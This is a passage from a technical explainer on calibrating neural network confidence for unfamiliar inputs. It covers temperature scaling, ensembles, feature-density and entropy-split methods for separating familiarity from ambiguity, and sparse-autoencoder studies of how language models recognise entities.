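| Cat or dog | Unfamiliar | 9.5% | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Animal group | Familiar | 10.4% | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| Animal group | Unfamiliar | 29.1% | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much confidence fell on unfamiliar inputs. If a network is overconfident in every confidence range, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the gender network's average confidence was about 98.5% for familiar faces and 96.2% for unfamiliar ones, a drop of about 2 points, while its accuracy fell by 12 points. For the animal groups, confidence fell by about 5 points and accuracy by 19. Both drops in confidence were much too small to maintain calibration.

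On the object task, the baseline network was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.005 on PASCAL VOC and 0.010 on COCO, and temperature scaling changed almost nothing. Both collections came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the unfamiliar COCO images were not very different from the VOC ones. Yet the network's recognition error, measured as one minus average precision, rose from 0.195 on VOC to 0.455 on COCO, so a large drop in performance does not always bring a large calibration error.

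In the other tasks, temperature scaling helped on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but not equally. It reduced the gender network's ECE by 73% on familiar faces but only 20% on unfamiliar ones. Li and Hoiem found that the fitted temperatures were too low for unfamiliar images. Raising them would generally have improved the probabilities for those images without making the probabilities for familiar images much worse. They suggest fitting the temperature partly on a small set of images collected differently from the training data.

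The ensemble had the lowest ECE on unfamiliar images in all three tasks in the table. Its ten networks were trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Where training data are scarce, their predictions tend to differ, which lowers the averaged confidence. This correction is incomplete, since the ensemble's ECE on unfamiliar faces was still over eight times its ECE on familiar ones. On familiar animals, the ensemble was worse calibrated than a single scaled network.

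The training sets had only 800 images for each animal group. If networks disagree less as training data accumulate, as Li and colleagues later argued, an ensemble might help less in a larger system. Larger comparisons have still favoured ensembles. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as mammograms from different scanners and tissue slides with different staining. Ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and changed images. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, large networks that had already learned from broad collections of images, gave the best results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers satellite images, and for five of its models the change in ECE at the strongest shift was more favourable with an ensemble than with temperature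 scaling.

### Adjusting confidence by closeness to known data

Li and Hoiem also tried giving each image its own temperature, based on a score for how novel it looked:

T(x) = T₀ + T₁ × novelty(x)

Here T₀ is the temperature for the most familiar images, and T₁ determines how much novelty raises it. In the two-group example, a perfect novelty score of 0 or 1 with T₀ = 0.75 and T₁ = 1.85 would correct both groups. In practice, this method did no better than ordinary temperature scaling. Fitting usually set T₁ to zero, perhaps because the familiar images used for fitting contained too little novelty to estimate its effect.

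Li and Hoiem then broke their own rule and fitted both values on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar faces. They judged the result by negative log-likelihood, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, where lower is better. The novelty-based temperature reached 0.297, compared with 0.313 for the ensemble and 0.328 for a single temperature, both fitted on the same mix. The novelty score therefore contained information that could improve the probabilities. Turning it into a probability required labelled unfamiliar examples, because familiarity alone does not determine how often the network is right.

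Tomani and colleagues proposed a more recent version of this idea, density-aware calibration, in 2023. It measures the distance from an input's features to their nearest neighbours at several layers of the network and uses these distances to adjust the temperature. Kim and Kwon (2024) instead derive each input's temperature from its energy score, and fit the method using some images unrelated to the task. In their tests on artificially corrupted photographs, combining the two methods gave the best results.

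Roschewitz and colleagues tested both methods on realistic changes and found that methods designed for unfamiliar data did not necessarily offer significant improvements over simpler ones. For single networks, the most effective step was to add a small number of unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the calibration data, and this worked with every calibration method they used. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the unrelated images rather than from a more refined measure of familiarity. But better calibration on changed images often meant worse calibration on familiar ones, a trade-off that a good measure of familiarity ought to avoid.

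Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, use neighbours differently, to estimate whether an answer is likely to be right. For each image, they find the most similar images in a held-out set, judged by the distance between features. They then check how much probability the network gave to each neighbour's correct label:

neighbour's score = 1 − probability of its correct label

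The method sets a cutoff q at a high quantile of these scores, such as the value that 90% of them do not exceed. It counts a class as plausible if the network gives that class a probability of at least 1 − q for the new image. If the network's answer is the only plausible class, the method treats it as probably correct, and otherwise as probably wrong.

Suppose an image gets a probability of 0.90 for "dog" and 0.06 for "cat". If the network did well on the neighbours and q is 0.30, a class needs a probability of at least 0.70, so only "dog" is plausible. If it did badly and q is 0.95, the minimum falls to 0.05, so "cat" is plausible too and the answer counts as probably wrong.

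The method calibrates the two groups separately. For answers that are probably correct, it fits a rising step function that converts the network's probabilities into observed frequencies, a technique called isotonic regression. For the others, it pulls each probability p towards an equal split among the C classes:

adjusted probability = β × p + (1 − β) / C

With β = 0.5 and ten classes, the probability for "dog" falls from 0.90 to 0.50. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Gharoun and colleagues report fewer confident mistakes than with ordinary isotonic regression or training with focal loss. They also report a competitive expected calibration error (ECE).

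However, the reduced value of 0.50 depends on the chosen β, not on how often such answers are right, so it is a useful warning but not a calibrated probability. The method also relies on how well the network handles an image's nearest neighbours, and does not account for how similar they are to the image. Even a very strange image has nearest neighbours. A shoe with strokes like a 7 would probably have real 7s as neighbours, and if the network had recognised those easily, the method would treat "7" as probably correct. The experiments could not reveal this problem because Gharoun and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the test images came from the same source as the training images.

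### Warming up on noise

Overconfidence may begin before a network has seen any data. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) trace it to the random weights with which training normally starts. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, according to *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, a press release from KAIST, the South Korean university where Cheon and Paik work.

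Cheon and Paik report that an untrained network with random weights already prefers some classes and gives them more confidence than chance would justify. Their remedy is a short warm-up, inspired by the spontaneous activity in animals' brains before birth. They generate images of pure noise and give each one a random label, drawing new images and labels at every training step. Because the labels have nothing to do with the images, the network cannot learn to predict them. The best it can do is give every class the same probability, which is 10% for ten classes.

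After the warm-up, the network's confidence was close to 10% on noise and on two datasets it had not been trained on, CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers. Its accuracy was also at chance, so it was well calibrated even though it had learned nothing about either dataset.

Cheon and Paik then trained simple networks of two to six layers on between 500 and 32,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without the warm-up. They tested ten six-layer networks of each kind, trained on 4,000 photographs, on new CIFAR-10 images. Average confidence was clearly higher than accuracy without the warm-up, but the difference was not statistically significant with it. The reduction was highly significant, though ten networks are too few to show that the difference had vanished. The warm-up also lowered the ECE at every network depth and amount of training data, most of all for deep networks with little data,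 where overconfidence is usually worst.

The warm-up also made the networks more accurate, which could have explained the better calibration. Cheon and Paik therefore compared networks with and without the warm-up at points in training where their accuracy was the same. Those with the warm-up were still better calibrated.

The unknown inputs for the CIFAR-10 networks were images of house numbers from SVHN. The warm-up brought average confidence on these images significantly closer to 10%. It also raised the AUROC for separating SVHN images from CIFAR-10 photographs by confidence alone.

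The experiment is good evidence that the starting weights affect later confidence, because the networks differed only in the warm-up. It does not show that random weights are the main cause of overconfidence in general. Cheon and Paik also found that overconfidence grew with network size and shrank with more training data. Networks such as ConvNeXt normally start from random weights too, yet Hekler and colleagues found them underconfident.

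House numbers are also a fairly easy test of unfamiliarity. In Hein and colleagues' work, training on noise did not change a CIFAR-10 network's confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs. Cheon and Paik's method differs because the network trains on noise before it sees real data, but they did not test it on objects that resemble the training classes. They acknowledge that their tasks were simple and their networks small.

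House numbers also have no correct label among the CIFAR-10 classes, so low confidence on them shows better detection of unfamiliar inputs, not calibration on unfamiliar inputs that the network could classify correctly. Corrupted photographs of known objects would test that kind of calibration. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) uses them to evaluate a different training method, and reports that the method has a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of corruption on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

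## Can familiarity be separated from calibrated uncertainty?

Li and Hoiem used a novelty score to adjust each image's confidence. This can help only if the two scores carry different information. Softmax confidence alone may be low because an image is unfamiliar or because a familiar image fits two labels, and these problems need different remedies. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) suggest asking a human or a better model when an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar. If the object is hidden from view, nobody can identify it, so a new picture is needed.

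### A two-by-two test

Separating familiarity from calibrated uncertainty requires two scores. The familiarity score should change with how closely an input matches the training data when ambiguity is held fixed. The ambiguity score should change with how evenly the possible labels fit the input when familiarity is held fixed, and it should be computed from probabilities that match observed frequencies. Testing both scores requires four kinds of input, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can each be ambiguous or unambiguous.

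| | Clear | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A handwritten 7 | A handwritten digit between 1 and 7 |
| Unfamiliar | A 7 made of neon tubing | A neon digit between 1 and 7 |

The familiarity score should differ only between rows, and the ambiguity score should differ only between columns. The unfamiliar inputs are digits in a new style rather than objects such as shoes, because a shoe has no correct digit label, clear or ambiguous.

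Many benchmarks use only clear images, so they can't distinguish a score that measures novelty alone from one that also measures ambiguity. Suppose novelty and ambiguity can each be 0 or 1, and compare a pure novelty score with the sum of novelty and ambiguity. On clear images ambiguity is always 0, so the two scores are identical and both reach an AUROC of 1. If half of the familiar images are ambiguous, the pure score still has an AUROC of 1, but the sum gives an ambiguous handwritten digit (familiar) the same value as a clear neon one (novel). Half of the comparisons between novel and familiar images are then ties, which count as half a success, so the sum's AUROC falls to 0.75.

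The sum would also pass a test that checked only whether a score rises with novelty and with ambiguity. de Jong and colleagues call this the "total uncertainty trap". They conclude that a test must also check that each score stays constant when only the other kind of uncertainty changes.

### Feature density and softmax entropy

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, or DDU, computes the two scores from different parts of one network. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, first train an ordinary classifier. They then take the features of all training images and fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class, using the average and spread of its features. The density of a new image's features is

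q(z) = Σₖ (share of class k) × N(z; averageₖ, covarianceₖ)

where N is the Gaussian density. The value of q(z) is the familiarity score. The ambiguity score is the entropy of the softmax probabilities:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same amount.

For a new image, the method first checks feature density. If the density is low, the image is unfamiliar and the softmax output should not be trusted. If the density is high, higher softmax entropy indicates a more ambiguous image. Temperature scaling can improve the probabilities without affecting the density, because it changes the logits but not the features.

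Mukhoti and colleagues also explain why one model should not supply both scores. A classifier gives its best probabilities when training maximises log p(label | z), the log-probability of the correct label given the features, while a density model is best when it maximises log q(z), the log-density of the features. A mixture with one Gaussian per class generally cannot maximise both. In a synthetic example with 4% wrong labels, a mixture fitted to features and labels together assigned no ambiguity to a point that the label noise had made ambiguous. The argument covers only this type of mixture, but it gives a mathematical reason why a good measure of familiarity need not yield calibrated probabilities.

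### Feature collapse

Density cannot distinguish an unfamiliar image from training images if their features match. Pearce and colleagues measured this problem as feature overlap, and other researchers call it feature collapse.

To prevent it, DDU encourages the network to preserve distances between inputs approximately:

K_L × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(z₁, z₂) ≤ K_U × d(x₁, x₂)

Here d is a distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit prevents two different inputs from receiving the same features. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the features far.

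The network approaches these limits by combining residual connections with spectral normalisation. Residual connections add each block's input to its output, so the block computes x + g(x). Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer's weights can stretch the difference between any two inputs. If g changes by at most 0.9 times the distance between two inputs, the block's outputs are between 0.1 and 1.9 times as far apart as the inputs.

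This worst-case guarantee is weak for a deep network because ten such blocks could still shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion. Distance between raw images is also a poor guide to meaning. Moving a 7 a few pixels sideways may change more pixels than turning it into a 1. The constraint therefore makes collapse less likely but doesn't ensure that the features capture the differences that matter.

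*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows the effect on two interlocking crescents of points, a standard toy dataset. An ordinary softmax classifier was certain everywhere except at the boundary between the crescents. A network with an output layer designed to measure distance from the training data was still certain far from the data when its earlier layers were unconstrained. Constraining those layers with spectral normalisation and residual connections made the network certain on the crescents and uncertain elsewhere, including in the gap between them.

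### The ambiguous-digit experiment

Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which combines MNIST digits with artificial ones that have several plausible labels. They trained networks on this mixture and used Fashion-MNIST clothing images as unfamiliar input.

Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but it could not distinguish clothing from digits because its values for clothing ranged from low to high. In a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, the feature densities of digits and clothing did not overlap, but those of clear and ambiguous digits did. In LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without residual connections, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped as well.

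In another test, the constrained network trained on increasingly large portions of Dirty-MNIST. Feature density rose while softmax entropy stayed roughly the same. This would be expected if density reflects missing knowledge that more data can supply, while entropy reflects ambiguity that remains.

The difference between the scores was clearer when they were used to select training examples. Training started with 20 labelled digits, and each round added labels for the five images with the highest uncertainty, from a pool of about 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. With softmax entropy, accuracy peaked at about 50% because most of the selected digits were ambiguous and did little to improve the network. With feature density, accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels.

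However, the experiment covers only three of the four cells. Mukhoti and colleagues consider ambiguity meaningful only for inputs that the training source could produce, because the probability of a label given an impossible input is undefined. This is reasonable for clothing, but people can read a neon 7 and disagree about whether a neon digit is a 1 or a 7. For such images, DDU flags the softmax output as unreliable but gives no probability that the answer is right. It separates familiarity from calibrated uncertainty among familiar inputs but provides no calibrated score for the second row of the table.

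On larger images, DDU's advantage depended on the architecture. The table gives AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images. The last column uses disagreement among five networks for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. ImageNet-O contains difficult novel images.

| Network and training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy | Feature density | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.972 |
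| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.555 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.566 |

These datasets contain few ambiguous images, so the results show how well density detects novelty but not whether ambiguity affects density. Even for novelty, an AUROC of 0.594 is only slightly better than chance. VGG-16, which had neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation, gained almost nothing.

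### Splitting the entropy of several networks

Ensembles offer another way to get two scores. So do Bayesian networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights and draw several sets of weights from it. Either way, one can average the predictions and split the entropy of the average into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

H[average of pₘ] = average of H[pₘ] + I

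Here pₘ is the list of class probabilities from member m. The average entropy is the ambiguity score. The remainder I, the mutual information, is the score for missing knowledge. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

Suppose there are two members and two classes, "1" and "7". With logarithms to base 2, total entropy can be at most 1 bit.

| Probability of "7", member A | Probability of "7", member B | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
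|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The second and third rows have the same average prediction, 0.50, and the same total entropy. In the second, both members predict close to 0.50, indicating an ambiguous digit, while in the third, each gives nearly all its probability to a different answer. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites a proof that no function of the predicted class probabilities alone can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, as these rows illustrate. Distinguishing them requires information about the members or some other separate signal.

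The third row also shows why softmax entropy is erratic on clothing. The ensemble has the maximum possible uncertainty, but either member alone would look certain. Mukhoti and colleagues proved more generally that if an ensemble's members disagree more about one input than about another with similar total entropy, at least one member must have *lower* softmax entropy on the first input. Someone who deploys a single network cannot know in advance whether it is such a member.

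The split has its own weakness in the bottom-right cell of the two-by-two table. Total entropy has a maximum, so when the members' average entropy reaches it, disagreement must be zero, however unfamiliar the input is. De Jong and colleagues consider this a major limitation of the method. Disagreement is also zero if every member confidently labels a shoe as a 7, as in the first row, because an ensemble can't reveal a mistake that all its members share.

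### Are the paired scores really distinct?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods. For the twelve that produce a range of predictions, it split the entropy as above and computed the rank correlation between average entropy and disagreement. Rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Images that scored high on ambiguity nearly always scored high on disagreement too, so having both scores added little.

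Scores for ambiguity and unfamiliarity can be highly correlated even when both are accurate. Suppose 100 test images include 40 that are clear and familiar, 40 that are ambiguous and unfamiliar, 10 that are clear and unfamiliar, and 10 that are ambiguous and familiar. Two perfect scores would have a correlation of 0.6 because most of the ambiguous images are also unfamiliar. De Jong and colleagues prove more generally that accurate scores must correlate when the true uncertainties do.

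Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated this objection. Ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet, so networks train on fewer of them, and some correlation is unavoidable. They estimated its size by comparing human disagreement about each image's label with the networks' scores for missing knowledge, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. The estimate depends on scores whose accuracy is in question, but 0.45 is far below 0.78.

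They also found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance and the softmax output of an ordinary network. The distance was the best score for detecting corrupted photographs and had no correlation with human disagreement about labels, as a familiarity score should. But it was the only method tuned on the same kind and strength of corruption as the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity.

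The other half of the pair is less satisfactory, because softmax uncertainty correlated with human disagreement but also rose on corrupted images. Every method in the comparison detected the corrupted images with an AUROC of at least 0.675. DDU had the lowest value, although it had done well in its original tests. Mucsányi and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and used corrupted ImageNet photographs, whereas most of the original tests used smaller images from other datasets.

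A low correlation between two scores does not prove that they separate familiarity from uncertainty either, since a random score would also have a low correlation with any other. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.048 between its scores for ambiguity and missing knowledge when detecting objects in video. The ambiguity score had a correlation of 0.48 with the detector's errors, so it carried some information. As evidence for the missing-knowledge score, the paper reports that it fell as networks grew larger. This is consistent with the score measuring missing knowledge on average, but does not show that it identifies which objects are unfamiliar.

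The choice of test cases can also change the correlation. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between the two scores reached 0.91 for one Bayesian network. It fell when the researchers removed the cases with the highest total uncertainty, and the paper concludes that the networks had learned to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. But removing cases where both scores are high tends to lower their correlation anyway, so the drop is weak evidence of separation.

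### Changing one cause at a time

de Jong and colleagues avoided these problems by changing the training data. In one experiment they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of a dataset, which should change missing knowledge but leave ambiguity alone. In the other they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which adds ambiguity without changing the images. They used the loss of accuracy in each experiment to measure how much uncertainty the change had added.

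Their Uncertainty Disentanglement Error averages four deviations from the ideal:

UDE = ¼ × (|r(a, A) − 1| + |r(e, E) − 1| + |r(a, E)| + |r(e, A)|)

Here a and e are the estimated ambiguity and missing knowledge, A and E are the true amounts, and r is a correlation. The first two terms test whether each estimate follows its own true amount, and the last two test whether it is uncorrelated with the other. A perfect pair of estimates has a UDE of 0. These are the sizes of the four correlations for models trained from scratch, using the entropy split.

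| Score | What changed | Ideal | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | Label noise | 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement | Amount of data | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Average entropy | Amount of data | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Disagreement | Label noise | 0 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

On ImageNet, disagreement behaved almost exactly as a measure of missing knowledge should. Average entropy failed to isolate label noise, because it changed nearly as closely with the amount of training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, average entropy generally rose as the networks were trained on more data, perhaps because networks trained on very few images are overconfident.

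Training history also mattered. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, both unwanted correlations exceeded 0.9 and the UDE rose from 0.33 to 0.55. Members that start from the same weights tend to disagree less. Mucsányi and colleagues also used a pretrained network for ImageNet, which may have raised their correlations, but according to de Jong and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 networks in Mucsányi's study were trained from scratch and also showed the problem.

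A common alternative to the entropy split did worse. It trains each network to predict a variance for every logit, then treats the average variance as a measure of ambiguity and the variation between networks as a measure of missing knowledge. Its average UDE over four datasets was between 0.51 and 0.73, depending on how the networks were sampled, compared with 0.36 to 0.46 for the entropy split.

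These experiments change whole training sets, so they measure average behaviour. The two-by-two test requires scores that can explain the uncertainty about a particular image, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good result in these experiments does not guarantee this.

### Tests with known uncertainty

With synthetic data, researchers can calculate the true uncertainty for every input. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took real inputs from 13 datasets and generated a numerical target for each from a random function with known noise. They could then work out which functions remained plausible given the training data, and how much those functions disagreed at each input.

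True noise and true disagreement had an average rank correlation of 0.42, so even perfect scores would have been correlated. For ensembles of neural networks, the two estimated scores were slightly less correlated than the true quantities. The largest excess, 0.58, came from a decision-tree method. Measured this way, the two scores overlap less than the earlier correlations suggested. But the study only covers predicting numbers, so it does not overturn the results for image classifiers.

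The scores looked worse when Wizgall and colleagues used a broader definition of missing knowledge, which includes the network's own error:

missing knowledge = spread of plausible functions + (their average − the prediction)²

Suppose the plausible values at some input average 10 with a variance of 1, but a network predicts 13, and its sampled predictions have a variance of only 0.25. The true value of missing knowledge is the variance of the plausible values plus the squared gap between 13 and 10, or 1 + 9 = 10. The network's own estimate is just 0.25 because its samples cluster around the wrong value. All the methods' estimates tracked the spread of plausible functions more closely than this fuller measure, so they often missed errors that their own samples shared. The estimates' rank correlations with the fuller measure ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

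Spectral normalisation helped in these tests, which supports DDU's use of this constraint. For four methods that estimate missing knowledge from a single network's features, it raised the rank correlation with the fuller measure by 0.10 or 0.11. Stronger ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights, gave at most half that gain. Ensembles did not benefit, because their score comes from disagreement between networks.

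In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) study classification directly. They generated two-dimensional points from two overlapping classes, so they knew the exact probability of each class at every location. They compared six methods, four of which use deep learning: an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, a network that outputs a distribution over probabilities (evidential deep learning), and a network that randomly switches off units during prediction (Monte Carlo dropout). The other two, Gaussian process classification and a Dirichlet process mixture model, are Bayesian methods that do not use neural networks.

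All six methods were well calibrated, but none of the four deep learning methods gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of evidence far from the training data. Even on a two-dimensional problem, a method can therefore be well calibrated on familiar inputs without reliably signaling unfamiliar ones. Because the data were deliberately simple, poor images or wrong labels are unlikely to explain the result, though it may not hold for every image task.

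Grefsrud and colleagues use a small counting problem to show what a method should report. If S of N training examples at some location belong to class 1, and every probability was equally plausible beforehand, then

estimated probability p = (S + 1) / (N + 2)

variance = p × (1 − p) / (N + 3)

With 500 of 1,000 examples in class 1, p is 0.50 and its standard deviation is 0.016. With 1 of 2 examples, p is still 0.50 but the standard deviation is 0.22, and with no examples it is 0.29. Here p measures ambiguity, while the standard deviation measures lack of evidence. Even in this case the separation is incomplete, because with 900 of 1,000 examples in class 1 the standard deviation falls below 0.010 although the number of examples is the same. Only the number of examples, N, measures familiarity alone, and a neural network has no such count for a new photograph.

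### When the difference is missing from the score

Wizgall and colleagues also trained models on the chemical measurements of white wines and tested whether the scores for missing knowledge could detect red ones. Most red wines lay far from the white ones, and the best scores reached an AUROC of 0.98, about the same as a simple distance measure. They then selected red and white test wines that were equally far from the training data. The two methods that had estimated missing knowledge best in the main tests fell to 0.53 and 0.55, and the best ensemble reached only 0.67. A classifier trained on labelled red and white wines still reached 0.95, so the measurements were enough to tell the wines apart, but the scores barely reflected the difference.

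This result also shows that a method can estimate missing knowledge well but detect novelty poorly. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar point using CIFAR-10H, which has many human labels for each image. The usual tests for these scores ranked different methods first, and the paper shows that each test has a different ideal score. A researcher who wants to estimate the reducible error in an answer therefore needs a different score from one who wants to know whether the input came from a new source.

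For images, the difference may already be lost by the last hidden layer, as it nearly was for the cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' three-class network. If it is lost, no score computed from that layer's features can recover it, and an ensemble can help only if some members retain information that others lose.

Success on Dirty-MNIST depended on features that kept clothing apart from digits and on training labels that reflected the digits' ambiguity, but many datasets have only one label per image. The method in *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* makes the label requirement explicit. It gives each kind of uncertainty its own parameters and trains the ambiguity score on a separate target, the estimated spread of correct labels. The proof that the two scores become uncorrelated assumes that the model's limitations are unrelated to ambiguity in the data.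 That assumption fails in ImageNet, where ambiguous images are also the rarer ones.

If a classifier's features don't capture what is new about an input, that information has to come from outside the classifier. One option is to multiply softmax confidence by a score based on how well a separate model reconstructs the input.

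## Do language models confuse recognising a subject with knowing the answer?

A language model is also a classifier. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary and using softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. Unlike a photograph, a question names a subject and asks for a particular fact about it. Training texts contain a great deal about the basketball player Michael Jordan but probably very little about his primary-school teachers. A model can therefore recognise a subject without knowing the fact. Here, recognising a subject means that the model's internal activations mark the name as familiar, and knowing a fact means that the model reliably gives the right answer.

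### Token probability, agreement and stated confidence

A language model's closest counterpart to an image classifier's confidence is the probability of the next token, which depends on wording as well as content. A model asked where someone was born could begin its answer with "He", "In" or the name of the city. These openings split the probability even if they all lead to the same city. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

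Agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question repeatedly. The answers can differ because models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can calculate agreement without repeating anything. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, measure how concentrated the probabilities are on one option:

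answer concentration = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the option probabilities and M is the number of options. The result is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all options are equally likely. These invented examples have four options each.

| Case | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Correct option | Probability of the correct option | Answer concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm and right | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
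| Firm and wrong | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | B | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Two candidates | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Pure guess | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | A | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Concentration can't distinguish a firm right answer from a firm wrong one, since it doesn't depend on which option is correct.

Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes as text. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model a question and the model's earlier answer, then asks it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of up to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (at least 0.9). The model generates this phrase as additional tokens, so it need not match the probabilities that produced the answer.

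The probability a model assigns to its answer, its stated confidence, and the agreement between its repeated answers could all reflect familiarity. A common phrase makes its usual next word probable even when the statement is false, and a popular misconception can produce the same wrong answer every time. Stated confidence may be high because people tend to write confidently about famous subjects. Agreement can be a better guide when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact, because its guesses may vary. But they won't vary if one guess is always the most plausible, such as "Japan" as the birthplace of anyone with a Japanese name.

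### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside language models for signs that they recognise a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of directions d:

x ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ(x) dⱼ + b

The strengths aⱼ are called latents, and b is a constant. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the number of active latents, so only a few of the many thousands are active for any token. That makes it easier to tell what each one responds to. These latents describe intermediate layers, unlike the features z of the last hidden layer.

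The main experiments used Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, in versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Ferrando and colleagues asked them about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a subject as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded everything in between. They then scored each latent:

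known-name score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Reversing the subtraction gives the unknown-name score. For each score, the chosen latent was the one whose lowest value across the four kinds of subject was highest, so it had to work for songs as well as for players. The best latents were in the middle layers. The known-name latent responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name latent to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Unknown-name latents also responded more often to 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

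Ferrando and colleagues label a subject as known if the model can recall some facts about it, so a latent that matches the label need not indicate whether the model can recall the particular fact in a question. They acknowledge that a model may guess some attributes correctly, or know a subject but fail on the attributes they chose.

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, they added a latent's direction to the activations while the chat version of the model processed a question:

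new x = x + α × d

Strengthening the unknown-name latent, with α set to about twice the length of the activation vector, made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues instead changed the weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction. Strengthening the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

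The latents came from autoencoders trained on the base model, before the fine-tuning that taught the chat model to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning used an existing recognition mechanism.

Recognition also affects how the model retrieves facts. Early attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, gather information about a name into its last token. Later heads extract an attribute, such as a birthplace, from that token and move it to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These later heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name latent reduced their attention even to known names, and strengthening the known-name latent increased it. The model therefore has more difficulty retrieving a name's attributes when it doesn't recognise the name.

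The models did poorly when asked directly whether they were sure they knew a subject. Gemma 2 2B favoured "yes" even for unknown names. The latents shifted its answers in the expected direction, though only slightly for unknown names.

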